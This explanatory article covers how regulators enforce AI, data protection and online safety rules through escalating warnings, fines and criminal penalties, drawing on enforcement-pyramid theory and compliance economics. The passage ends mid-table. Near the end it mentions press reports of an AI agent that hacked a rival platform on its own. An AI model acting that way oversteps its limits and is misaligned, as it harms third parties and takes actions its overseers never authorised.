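# Enforcing AI and algorithmic rules: warnings, rising fines and criminal penalties

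## What an enforcement ladder is

An enforcement ladder is a series of sanctions, from mild to severe, that a regulator moves up when a company keeps breaking a rule. The lowest steps, such as a reminder or a warning letter, cost the company almost nothing. The highest can close the business or send a manager to prison.

Four groups of digital rules have all or part of such a ladder. AI statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, govern how companies build and use AI systems. Data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs how they handle personal information. Online safety law, such as the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, requires websites and apps to deal with illegal content and protect children. A smaller group of rules covers automated decisions about people, such as which job applicants get an interview.

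### One breach, step by step

Suppose an employer screens applicants with an algorithm but has never obtained the legally required bias audit, an independent check on whether the tool favours one sex or race over another. New York City has such a law and enforces it mainly with civil fines. The steps below are drawn from several legal systems, and few regulators have all of them.

| Step | Cost to the company | Who takes it | What must be shown |
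|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Some staff time | Regulator | Nothing |
| Warning | Staff time, legal advice, perhaps bad publicity | Regulator | Grounds for concern |
| Compliance order | The price of the audit, or doing without the tool | Regulator or court | A breach, in most cases |
| Administrative or civil fine | The sum itself, and publicity | Regulator, tribunal or civil court | A breach, typically as more likely than not |
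| Periodic penalty | A sum for every day of delay | Regulator or court | Continued breach or refusal |
| Exclusion from the market | Use of the tool, or all revenue from it | Regulator or court | Usually a failure to correct, or a serious risk |
| Prosecution | A fine and a criminal record; for a person, possibly prison | Prosecutor, before a criminal court | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, in common-law countries |

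With a reminder, an official points out the duty and asks whether the employer has met it, without accusing it of a breach. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, allows staff to approach a company informally to make sure it understands the rules (*Online Safety Enforcement Guidance*, 2024).

A warning is a formal statement that a company is, or soon will be, in breach, and it requires no payment. Ofcom's warning letters set out its concerns, the changes it expects and the consequences of failing to make them. Ofcom generally doesn't decide whether the company has broken the law when it handles a problem this way, so it can send a warning on fairly thin evidence. Some laws add a cure period, a fixed time after notice in which the company can correct the breach and avoid any penalty. Warnings have a firmer legal footing under the GDPR, where they are among the formal powers of national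 data protection authorities, along with fines and bans on processing data (Zhou, 2025, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*).

The next step is a compliance order, a binding instruction to do or stop something. Disobeying it is itself a breach, so the employer can no longer choose when to act. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

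A fine is administrative or civil when a regulator, tribunal or civil court imposes it without a criminal conviction. In New York City, a hearing officer decides the case. The *Hearing Procedures* in the Rules of the City of New York require the city to prove its allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. A sworn summons counts as evidence of the facts in it unless the employer rebuts them. This standard is easy to meet when an audit is missing, since the employer either has the document or doesn't. The AI Act's article on fines sets no equivalent standard of proof. It leaves each member state to decide whether authorities or courts impose the fines, subject to safeguards in EU and national law.

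If the employer pays and carries on, the regulator may try to end the delay with a periodic penalty, which accrues for each day a breach or refusal continues. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave this power to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day that it defies an order, breaks a binding commitment or refuses an inspection. New York City's *NYC Local Law 144* has a similar effect because it treats each day of unlawful use as a separate violation.

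Exclusion takes a product or company off the market. When a company fails to correct its AI system in time, Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires the national authority to restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system. The measure is provisional at first, and is considered justified if neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months. In the UK, a court can order payment, advertising or internet access firms to stop serving a non-compliant website or app, which is called a business disruption measure. Exclusion hurts some companies much more than others. If a hiring tool is banned, an employer that used it goes back to reading applications by hand, while the firm that sold it may lose every customer in the country.

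This employer would probably never face prosecution, the last step. New York's penalties for a missing audit are civil, and the AI Act's article on penalties provides for administrative fines, though it lets member states add other measures.

### Civil or criminal, company or person

A criminal penalty differs from a civil fine because it requires a conviction. A court publicly declares the defendant guilty of an offence, after a trial with a higher standard of proof, and the record remains. Only a conviction can lead to prison as a punishment. The size of a fine does not distinguish the two, because an administrative fine set as a share of worldwide revenue can be far larger than any fine a criminal court would impose for the same conduct. Ofcom separates the two in its enforcement guidance, which covers investigations, orders and fines but not the Online Safety Act's criminal offences,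 for which a court can impose a financial penalty, imprisonment or both.

Sanctions also differ in whom they fall on. A fine on the company comes out of its owners' money, whoever made the decision, while a sanction on an individual falls on someone like the head of recruitment who knew about the audit and skipped it. Laws that penalize individuals often target senior managers, meaning people with a significant part in deciding how a company's activities are run, though the exact definition varies by statute.

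Both companies and individuals can face civil or criminal sanctions. Courts can convict companies, and Ofcom can hold an individual who controls an online service liable for the service's breach without a criminal trial. Regulators can also side with a company against its own manager. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the source of the field's best-known model, the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite imagine an agency facing a cooperative firm with one defiant plant manager. The agency prosecutes the manager, with the firm's help, and brings no charge against the firm.

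### Tiers, escalation and discretion

Penalties can vary from case to case for three different reasons, and only one of them makes a ladder.

Penalty tiers set different maximum fines for different kinds of breach, based on how serious each kind is. Escalation means a harsher response to the same company because it has repeated a breach or refused to end one. Discretion means the regulator may pick whichever step seems to fit, including a severe one at the start.

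The fines in the EU AI Act's *Article 99* are tiers, although they look like a ladder at first, because the cap depends on the type of breach and doesn't rise when a company repeats it. For the largest companies, the caps are 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, 3% for breaches of most other duties, and 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information. Hiring tools belong to the Act's high-risk class, whose main duties apply from 2 December 2027. An employer that breaks its duties as a user of such a tool will face the same 3% cap the first time and the fifth. If it then lies to the authority about what it did, the lie falls under the 1% cap, even though the employer's behaviour has become worse.

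The article also sets no fixed increase for repeat offenders. It lists factors that authorities should weigh when setting a fine, including the duration of the breach, intent and cooperation. The list does not name earlier breaches, although an authority could presumably count them under the catch-all for other aggravating factors. In principle, a first offender could receive the maximum fine if that were proportionate.

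The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York raises the standard penalty from $375 for a first violation to $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for a third within two years. This escalation is small in scale and stops at the third step.

Escalation also needs a rule about what counts as a fresh breach, or a regulator could punish the same failure twice by reissuing the same notice. The *Online Safety Act 2023* limits when Ofcom can repeat a provisional notice of contravention, its formal statement that it expects to find a breach. Ofcom can issue another over the same duty only if there has been a separate failure, the original failure has continued past a deadline in the first notice, or Ofcom has withdrawn that notice.

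Otherwise Ofcom largely uses its discretion, weighing the risk of harm, the strategic importance of the case and the resources it would take. It may then send a warning, agree a plan for improvement, open an investigation or drop the matter. It says it will always seek the least intrusive method, which favours the lower steps of the ladder, but it need not take each step in turn. It may even ask a court for business disruption measures before it has decided that a company broke the law. Ofcom also considers a company's past when choosing whether to act, and a history of breaches is one of the considerations in setting the fine, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*.

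Since July 2026 the AI Act has had something closer to a real ladder, though only for some systems. When the AI Office suspects a breach, it can open an investigation. The company may offer commitments, which the office can make binding, and the office can reopen the case if the company breaks them. Without an acceptable offer, the office sends preliminary findings. If it then confirms the breach, it adopts a decision that includes, where relevant, an order to comply within a reasonable period. Daily penalties can follow if the company disobeys. The office still has discretion, because it may attach a fine to that first decision without waiting to see whether the order works.

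The European Union reserved this procedure mainly for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, and for AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Act uses "general-purpose" for models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind large chatbots. A hiring assistant from a company that trained its own general-purpose model would therefore come under the AI Office, while one that a software vendor built on another company's model would normally stay with a national authority.

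### The enforcement pyramid

The theory behind enforcement ladders is older than any of the laws. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the ladder as an enforcement pyramid. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, an article on how the public reacts to such methods, calls the pyramid arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement.

Their example has six layers. The agency begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then temporarily shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence permanently. Prosecution is only the fourth layer, lower than many people would put it, presumably because a convicted firm can pay its fine and keep operating, while a firm without a licence has to stop. The area of each layer represents the share of enforcement that takes place there, and the base, persuasion,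 is by far the largest.

Ayres and Braithwaite's central claim is that the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid keep most cases at the bottom. A company that believes the regulator can and will escalate has a reason to settle while settling is cheap. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that the more severe the final sanction, the less often an agency will need tough measures.

An enforcement ladder works only if the company believes the regulator's threats, and severity alone doesn't make a threat believable. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real power is to withdraw a licence, such as one that can take a television station off the air. Using that power would be politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. The station's owners know this, so they have little reason to comply with the agency's demands. The middle steps of a ladder give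 the agency penalties it can realistically use.

The book's own evidence on this point is suggestive at best. Braithwaite and colleagues had sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced their rules, and found a cluster they called "benign big guns". These agencies had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the agencies were timid or too close to the industries they supervised. The data also could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals.

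Ayres and Braithwaite offered the pyramid's six layers as one example rather than a fixed sequence. They thought these layers might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking, and they wanted regulators to come back down when a company began to comply. Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower steps until they fail. He regards listening flexibly to the people involved as more fundamental than the pyramid itself.

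The top layer of the original model, loss of a licence, carries over badly to digital rules. A regulator can revoke the licence that a nursing home or broadcaster needs to operate, but an employer generally needs no licence to screen applicants by algorithm, and the vendor needs none to sell the tool. A ladder for such companies has to end instead in withdrawal of the product, a court order that cuts off a website's services, or the prosecution of a manager. For the most capable AI models, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers two options: a supervisory authority with power to punish non-compliance, and a licensing system. Licensing would give a regulator the top layer that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

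## Why escalate instead of punishing at once

A regulator that finds a breach could skip the lower steps and fine the company heavily straight away. The basic economic theory of deterrence gives it little reason to do anything else. In that theory, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a company complies if the chance of a sanction times its size is at least the cost of complying:

*p* × *F* ≥ *c*

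Here *p* is the chance of a sanction, *F* is its size and *c* is the cost of complying. Suppose an employer saves $100,000 a year by skipping a safeguard and has a one-in-ten chance of being fined each year. It will comply only if the fine is at least $1 million.

This condition doesn't depend on the company's past, so a first breach calls for the same fine as a fifth. It also suggests that a regulator could enforce a rule cheaply by inspecting very few companies and making the fine enormous. In practice, statutes, politics and the risk of bankrupting the company limit how large a fine can be. Yet many companies comply even where inspections are rare and fines are small. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) lists income tax, customs, antitrust, health and safety, and environmental rules as examples.

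Some of these companies are presumably honest or worried about their reputation, but two models from the 1980s show why even a company that cares only about money might comply. In both, the regulator treats a company according to what it did before.

### A game played many times

The political scientist John Scholz drew on two pollution cases in California. In one district, the rules required a firm to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas, but the firm and the local agency agreed on changes to production instead. These changes cut emissions more than the scrubber would have, and at lower cost. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

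Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, turned these cases into a partly hypothetical payoff table. Each cell gives the pollution removed per year and the firm's yearly cost.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

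No matter what the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict. If they meet only once, the firm evades and the agency is strict, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. Both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

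The result changes if the agency and the firm expect to meet again. In Scholz's model, the agency plays tit for tat. It starts out flexible, turns strict in the round after an evasion, and becomes flexible again once the firm has complied. A firm that always evades saves $1 million in the first round and then loses $1 million in every later round, because it pays $3 million instead of $2 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *w*, the value today of a dollar at stake in the next round, which reflects both discounting and the chance that there will be a next round. The later losses are worth *w*/(1 − *w*) million dollars today, so they exceed the first-round saving once *w* is above 0.5. Evading every other round stops being worthwhile at the same point. Scholz estimated *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial corporation, so most firms facing these payoffs should comply.

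If an agency is strict from the start and a firm expects strict treatment however it behaves, the firm has no reason to do more than the agency can force it to do.

The difference in how an agency treats cooperative and defiant firms also matters more than the size of the sanction. In another of Scholz's examples, firms cooperate without sanctions only if *w* is above 0.67. Scholz then adds an expected sanction of $1,000 for an evasive firm under strict enforcement, which is $150 lower if the firm complies and $450 lower if the agency is lenient. The threshold falls to 0.24. That fall comes entirely from the two reductions, so a larger sanction with the same reductions would leave the threshold at 0.24. By this logic, a big fine that falls equally on cooperative and defiant firms does nothing to encourage cooperation.

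The agency also has to stay lenient with firms that cooperate. It may be tempted to use the inspectors this frees up to press every firm harder. Scholz shows that firms can then end up complying while still facing the original strict enforcement, which gives them a reason to resist together.

Severe sanctions are still necessary for the firms that don't respond. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, an official in the US price control office during the Second World War, who thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule and about 5% would always break it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These percentages were his impression rather than measurements.

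### A trusted group and a watched group

The economist Winston Harrington reached a similar conclusion in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), without assuming that regulators and firms benefit from flexibility. He studied a regulator that can impose only limited fines and divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the trusted group and treats violators there mildly, but moves them to a watched group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. A watched firm can return to the trusted group by complying.

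Suppose complying costs a firm 100 per period and the fine is 200. The firm discounts future costs by a factor of 0.95 per period, so a cost of 100 next period counts as 95 today. The regulator inspects each trusted firm with probability 0.2. If the firm is violating, the regulator only warns it and moves it to the watched group. The regulator inspects each watched firm with probability 0.4, fines it if it is violating, and returns it to the trusted group if it is complying.

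Under Becker's condition, a watched firm should break the rule, because the expected fine is 0.4 × 200 = 80 and complying costs 100. But a firm that never complies stays in the watched group and pays an average of 80 in fines every period, which has a present value of 80 / (1 − 0.95) = 1,600.

The alternative is to comply when watched and violate when trusted. Let *W* be the present value of all the firm's future costs if it is now watched, and *T* the same value if it is now trusted:

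*W* = 100 + 0.95 × (0.4*T* + 0.6*W*)

*T* = 0.95 × (0.2*W* + 0.8*T*)

The solution is *W* ≈ 774 and *T* ≈ 613. Complying when watched therefore costs less than half as much as never complying. It costs the firm 20 more per period than the expected fine, but gives it a 0.4 chance of moving to a position that is better by 161. After discounting, that chance is worth about 61.

Firms enter the watched group at half the rate they leave it, so over time a firm is watched for a third of the periods and trusted for the rest. It complies a third of the time and never pays a fine. With the same fine and a flat inspection rate of 0.4 for everyone, it would never comply and would pay an average of 80 per period in fines. The regulator therefore gets compliance that the fine alone could not have produced, an effect economists call leverage.

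The scheme's main weakness is that the firm breaks the rule whenever it is trusted again, which in this example puts it in breach two thirds of the time. The regulator can improve on this by making trust harder to regain. If a watched firm found complying has only a one in five chance of returning to the trusted group, it is still better off complying while watched, and it now spends most of its time in the watched group. But at a one in ten chance, the firm stops complying altogether.

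| Inspection rule | Inspections per 100 periods | Share of time in compliance | Average fine per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone, 0.4 | 40 | 0% | 80 |
| Two groups, certain return | 27 | 33% | 0 |
| Two groups, one in five chance of return | 34 | 71% | 0 |
| Same chance for everyone, 0.5 | 50 | 100% | 0 |

If the regulator had enough inspectors to inspect every firm at a rate of 0.5, it wouldn't need two groups, because the expected fine would equal the cost of complying. The scheme helps a regulator that has too few inspectors and can't impose large fines.

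Another possible fix is a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can greatly reduce violations in theory. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period.

Cason and Gangadharan also tested the two-group scheme on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, who each chose 61 times whether to comply or violate under varying conditions. In the condition most like the example above, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the watched group was 150. A participant following the model exactly would always violate when trusted and always comply when watched. The students complied 11% of the time when trusted and 63% when watched. In a similar experiment by Clark and colleagues, the figures were 12% and 75%.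 Students playing for about $13 are a weak guide to how a corporate legal department would behave, but they did respond to an incentive that came entirely from future periods.

Theorists have disputed whether the model describes real enforcement. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*, argues that the result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation for high compliance with few penalties, in which an agency tolerates breaches in some contexts to get more compliance in others. High compliance despite small fines therefore doesn't prove that escalation is the cause.

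### What escalation is worth in air pollution

The best estimate of what escalation achieves comes from US air pollution enforcement. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (*Escalation of Scrutiny*, 2020) studied how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats industrial plants that repeatedly break the rules. Their data cover 2007 to 2013 and include more than 2.3 million plant-quarters, each recording one plant over three months.

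The EPA and its state counterparts put plants into three categories: in compliance, regular violator and high priority violator. A plant becomes a high priority violator for particularly serious or repeated violations. To leave that category, it has to resolve every outstanding violation, including any that would not have put it there. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's 2018 working paper, an earlier version of the study, reports that regulators inspected 8.5% of compliant plants, 23.4% of regular violators and 39.6% of high priority violators in an average quarter. Average fines per quarter, counting the many quarters with no fine, were about $40, $610 and $8,050 respectively. Part of the increase could reflect worse violations, which the researchers tried to allow for in their model.

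An oil refinery in Texas is an example of how the system works. In 2011 it leaked benzene and other chemicals because a valve that should have been open was closed, and it became a high priority violator. The next year it had a minor release much like several before it, but the fine was twice as large because the refinery was now in that category. It left the category in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

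To estimate the value of this system, the researchers built a model in which a plant out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. They used plants' actual investments to infer how burdensome plants find fines, inspections, high priority status and the investment itself. They then simulated what the same plants would do under other rules.

In one simulation, all violators faced the same fines whatever their status. With total fines held constant, pollution damage rose by 164%. Keeping pollution damage constant instead required fines to rise by 519%. These figures are from the published paper, and the working paper's were 167% and 533%. In the working paper, with total fines constant, the share of plants in high priority status rose from 1.3% to 30% and inspections more than doubled.

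Making the top step harsher achieved much less. Doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3%.

All of these figures come from simulations with an estimated model. The EPA never abolished escalation, so nobody has observed how plants would behave without it. The simulations without escalation also left out the other consequences of high priority status, such as bad publicity, so the results measure the effect of removing the whole status, not just its higher fines. The model does not account for the possibility that a plant might close.

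Escalation also helps more when plants' costs differ. When Blundell and colleagues ran a version in which all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21%, with a margin of error that included no change. When costs differ, the regulator can't tell in advance which plants can comply cheaply. Under escalation, those plants invest while fines are still low, and the regulator needs high fines only for the rest. A single fine for everyone is either too low to make the high-cost plants invest or higher than most plants require. The benefit here comes mainly from hidden differences in cost, which Raymond saw as a threat to Harrington's result.

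In the working paper, Blundell and colleagues also simulated something close to immediate punishment, with every violator charged for the full harm of its extra pollution. Damage fell 13% below its actual level, so this controlled pollution better than escalation did, but total fines were 182 times higher. They point out that the EPA can't easily impose such fines, partly because it would lose political support if it drove plants out of business over small infractions. An agency that could fine that heavily without harming itself would have much less need to escalate.

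New York City's small penalties for unlawful hiring tools are the kind of restricted fine Harrington had in mind, but the EU AI Act's turnover-based caps are far less restrictive on paper. The case for escalation under the Act therefore has to rest more on the effort and political difficulty of imposing a large fine, and on Scholz's argument that cooperation gets better results.

Evidence from water pollution in the US suggests that mild steps do little by themselves. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found no detectable effect of non-monetary sanctions on compliance, but one additional fine reduced violations across the state by an average of two thirds in the following year, including its effect through the regulator's reputation with other plants. These findings are compatible with Harrington's model, where a warning costs the firm nothing and works only because it brings the firm closer to a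 fine.

### Objections to climbing step by step

Escalation is meant to respond to defiance, but regulators can misjudge what kind of company they are dealing with. In *Really Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholars Baldwin and Black (2008) argue that competition and industry culture often influence companies more than the regulator does, so a company may ignore a warning for reasons that a second warning won't change. If most offenders in an industry are known to be unwilling to listen, starting with persuasion wastes time. Baldwin and Black would often prefer regulators to study the types of firm first and choose a response that suits them.

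Regulators can also trust a firm too much. Scholz mentions interviews in which many US workplace safety inspectors recalled a firm that had used its good record to get casual inspections and then cheated.

Braithwaite, who helped devise the enforcement pyramid, later accepted part of this criticism. He still recommends that regulators start with negotiation, but then keep negotiating with well-meaning firms, use deterrence against calculating ones, and revoke the licences of incompetent or irrational ones. This requires even more judgement from the regulator. A system like Harrington's requires less because it is based on the company's record, regardless of motive.

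With AI, even the record may be hard to interpret. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in the supply chain sees the whole system. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while the business using it may not know those limitations. If an AI system causes the same breach twice, the business may be defiant, or it may not understand the software it uses. In the second case, harsher treatment could still work by persuading the business to stop using the system, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

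There is also little evidence that regulators escalate in the way the theory recommends. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) surveyed businesses about how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations and how the businesses had responded. They found few signs of tit for tat. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it changed behaviour and none that it changed attitudes.

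In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) used answers to the same survey from 999 large Australian businesses to study their opinions of the country's competition and consumer regulator. Businesses that saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed compliance better. Seeing it only as a threat had a weaker effect. But only a minority saw it as both, and the businesses' own resources and management styles probably mattered more than their view of the regulator. The survey also can't rule out that well-run companies simply get on better with regulators. Together, the two studies are better evidence that tit for tat is rare than that it fails.

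A company's view of a rule may affect whether it accepts a harsher response as fair. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* proposes that the strategy is more likely to succeed where people morally support the law's content and the legislator's authority, but this is a hypothesis, not a test result.

A repeated game also requires the regulator to deal with the same firm often, and Baldwin and Black note that in some industries this happens too rarely. In the early 1980s, according to Scholz, the US workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy division had one for every 63.

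Slow detection lowers *w*, just as rare meetings do. If a firm's *w* is 0.8 when detection takes one year, it falls to 0.64 when detection takes two. Cooperation in the pollution example requires a *w* above 0.5, so it breaks down once detection takes a little over three years. An authority might notice a missing document within days but take years to establish that a company trained a model on unlawful data.

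The problem is worse if companies are racing for a single prize. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that can skip safety work to reach a valuable new capability first. A company caught doing so has to slow down. In the model, some companies are safe only if they see that the regulator is good at detecting unsafe work. The model doesn't include warnings followed by harsher penalties, but it suggests why that approach could fail. If a company's first breach wins it the race, the threat of harsher treatment next time does little to deter it.

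These objections apply more to some companies than others. The largest AI developers release new models often and deal with the same authorities each time, so their situation is close to the game Scholz described. An employer that buys one hiring tool may never hear from the regulator.

When a company answers to several regulators, they can send it conflicting messages. Baldwin and Black studied enforcement by the UK's environment department in 2005 and found responsibilities scattered among different bodies. For example, illegal waste dumping involved the department, local authorities and the police. In the EU, both a data protection authority and a national authority under the AI Act can oversee the same hiring algorithm. Unless the two share records, each may treat the company as a first offender.

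Escalation can also seem unfair. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who objects that a company that has done widespread harm is treated gently if it cooperates, while a defiant company is punished heavily for a minor breach. Guidelines can limit such differences, but they may make the system slow and bureaucratic. Penalty tiers help a little, because a minor breach carries a lower maximum penalty even for a defiant company.

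### AI breaches that can wait for a warning, and those that can't

In Harrington's model, a company complies under scrutiny and lapses afterwards because complying costs it money in every period. Many AI duties also have running costs, such as paying people to moderate content, review automated decisions or monitor a system after release. A company can cut these people's hours soon after the regulator stops watching. New York's bias audit is also a recurring cost, because it must be no more than a year old.

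Other duties have mostly one-time costs, as installing a scrubber does. Examples are building age checks into a website, adding activity logs to a hiring tool and writing a model's missing documentation. Suppose the company in the worked example can pay 1,000 once instead of 100 every period. While trusted, it still waits, because a warning costs it nothing and the first inspection comes, on average, in the fifth period. Once watched, it faces fines with a present value of 1,600, so it pays the 1,000. Afterwards it has no reason to undo the work.

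For this kind of breach, the ladder delays compliance but does not lead to repeated relapses. A flat inspection rate of 0.4 would have avoided the delay, since the company would have faced the same fines from the start and complied immediately. But it would have required more inspections, even after the company had done so. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* applies Harrington's approach to this kind of decision, where the prospect of closer scrutiny adds to the cost of holding out.

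A regulator can accept more delay when the harm can be repaired. A company with incomplete documentation can usually finish it later with little lost. Harm from a biased hiring tool is harder to undo. The employer can correct the tool and reconsider recent applicants, but people rejected months ago may have taken worse jobs elsewhere. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cause permanent harm because anyone can copy them, and an order to withdraw the model won't delete the copies.

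Baldwin and Black argue that potentially catastrophic risks may call for going straight to the upper steps. The pyramid allows this because starting low is only a presumption. But a regulator doesn't always know in advance which breach will be catastrophic.

Starting with a warning is more likely to go wrong with AI agents, because they choose how to reach a goal and act without human approval. According to Reed and colleagues, supervising such systems after the event becomes ineffective. They cite press reports from July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. A warning letter sent after a break-in is too late to prevent it, although it might prevent another.

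When a harmful system is still running, the regulator can order the company to suspend it and decide on punishment later. The order protects people whatever the company's motives were, and the regulator can still take a first offence into account when it considers a fine. An order doesn't help once a model's weights have been published or an attack is complete. To prevent those harms, rules have to apply before release, as they tend to for self-driving vehicles, which need testing and certification before anyone can use them.

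## Reminders, warnings and time to correct

The mildest enforcement measures all give a company time to comply before it has to pay anything. They differ in what starts that period, what ends it, and whether the company is entitled to it.

| Step | When it starts | How it ends | Can a company demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | When the regulator decides to write | Without any formal result | No |
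| Warning or reprimand | When the regulator expects or finds a breach | The case closes, or an order or fine follows | No |
| Cure period | When the company receives a notice | The company corrects the breach, or the regulator can sue | Yes, if the statute guarantees it |
| Grace period | When the law takes effect | On a date that is the same for everyone | It applies to all companies |

A regulator can send a general reminder to a whole industry, including companies that already comply. Nothing happens automatically to a company that ignores the reminder, but it will struggle to claim later that it didn't know the rule.

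Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can issue a warning when a company's plans are likely to break the law, and a reprimand when the company has already broken it. The authority can end the case with a reprimand. But it must consider relevant earlier breaches when it sets a fine, so a company that has been reprimanded can face a larger fine for its next breach.

A company can't demand either one, because the authority may fine it for a first breach. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about a German savings bank, that an authority need not take any corrective step if the company has already dealt with the breach and a sanction isn't needed. Similarly, the AI Act lets member states include warnings among their penalties, but its article on penalties doesn't require an authority to warn a company before fining it.

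### Cure rights in Texas and Colorado

Some US states take this choice away from the regulator. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans certain AI practices, such as building or using a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If the state's attorney general concludes that a company has broken the Act, he must tell it in writing which provisions are at issue and then wait 60 days before suing.

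He can't sue if the company cures the breach in that time and sends him a written statement. The statement must say that the company has corrected the breach, documented how it did so, and changed its internal policies to prevent further violations. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, these changes must address violations in general, not just the one in the notice. The right to cure has no expiry date.

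A company that doesn't cure a curable breach, or that breaks its written statement, faces a civil penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 per violation. For a breach that the court considers uncurable, the range is $80,000 to $200,000, and a continued violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The Act doesn't define "uncurable", so companies can't be sure in advance which penalty they face.

Colorado gives companies a weaker right to correct violations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and insurance, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Before taking action, the attorney general must notify the company and give it 60 days to correct the violation, but only if he considers a correction possible. He doesn't have to offer this period if he can show that the company broke the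 law knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the software vendor Callvu's *The Evolving Landscape of Regulatory Compliance AI* (2026).

Colorado's cure right also ends on 1 January 2030. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to meet them. These figures would be useful because few regulators publish anything similar. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure right and lapses with it, so the law guarantees only two reports.

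### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires companies to label AI-generated content, among other duties. Businesses had asked the government to suspend these duties. The government refused and granted a grace period only for fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*).

South Korea's science ministry will generally defer investigations as well as fines for at least one year, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry will make an exception for serious cases, which the news site Digital Today lists as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. A company that only fails to label its images is therefore unlikely to be investigated or fined for now. A critique published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,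 quotes the ministry as describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

The EU did something similar on a smaller scale. Providers of general-purpose AI models had duties from August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026.

A grace period gives companies a reason to comply by the date it ends, because after that even a first breach can lead to a fine. Under a cure right, a company can wait to comply until the regulator finds its breach, which may never happen. The weakness of South Korea's approach is that the grace period is only a minimum ("at least"), so companies that expect the ministry to extend it can also put off complying.

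### Letters to website owners

The best experiment on warnings about a digital rule is reported in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020). The researchers scanned about 1.3 million German websites for those that used Google Analytics, a tool that counts and tracks visitors, without turning on a setting that shortens each visitor's IP address. A German court had recently ruled that leaving this setting off broke data protection law. The researchers found the fault on 12.7% of the sites.

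They then randomly assigned 4,754 of these sites to a control group, which heard nothing, or to one of 18 groups sent different messages. The messages came by letter or email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. Some described the fault only as a privacy problem, some added that it broke the GDPR, and some also mentioned the GDPR's fines of up to 4% of annual turnover. Owners who hadn't fixed the fault after a month got a reminder.

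By the end of the two-month study, 56.6% of the owners who received a message had corrected the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The wording made a large difference even before the reminders went out.

| Message | Share corrected within about five weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Privacy problem | 30% |
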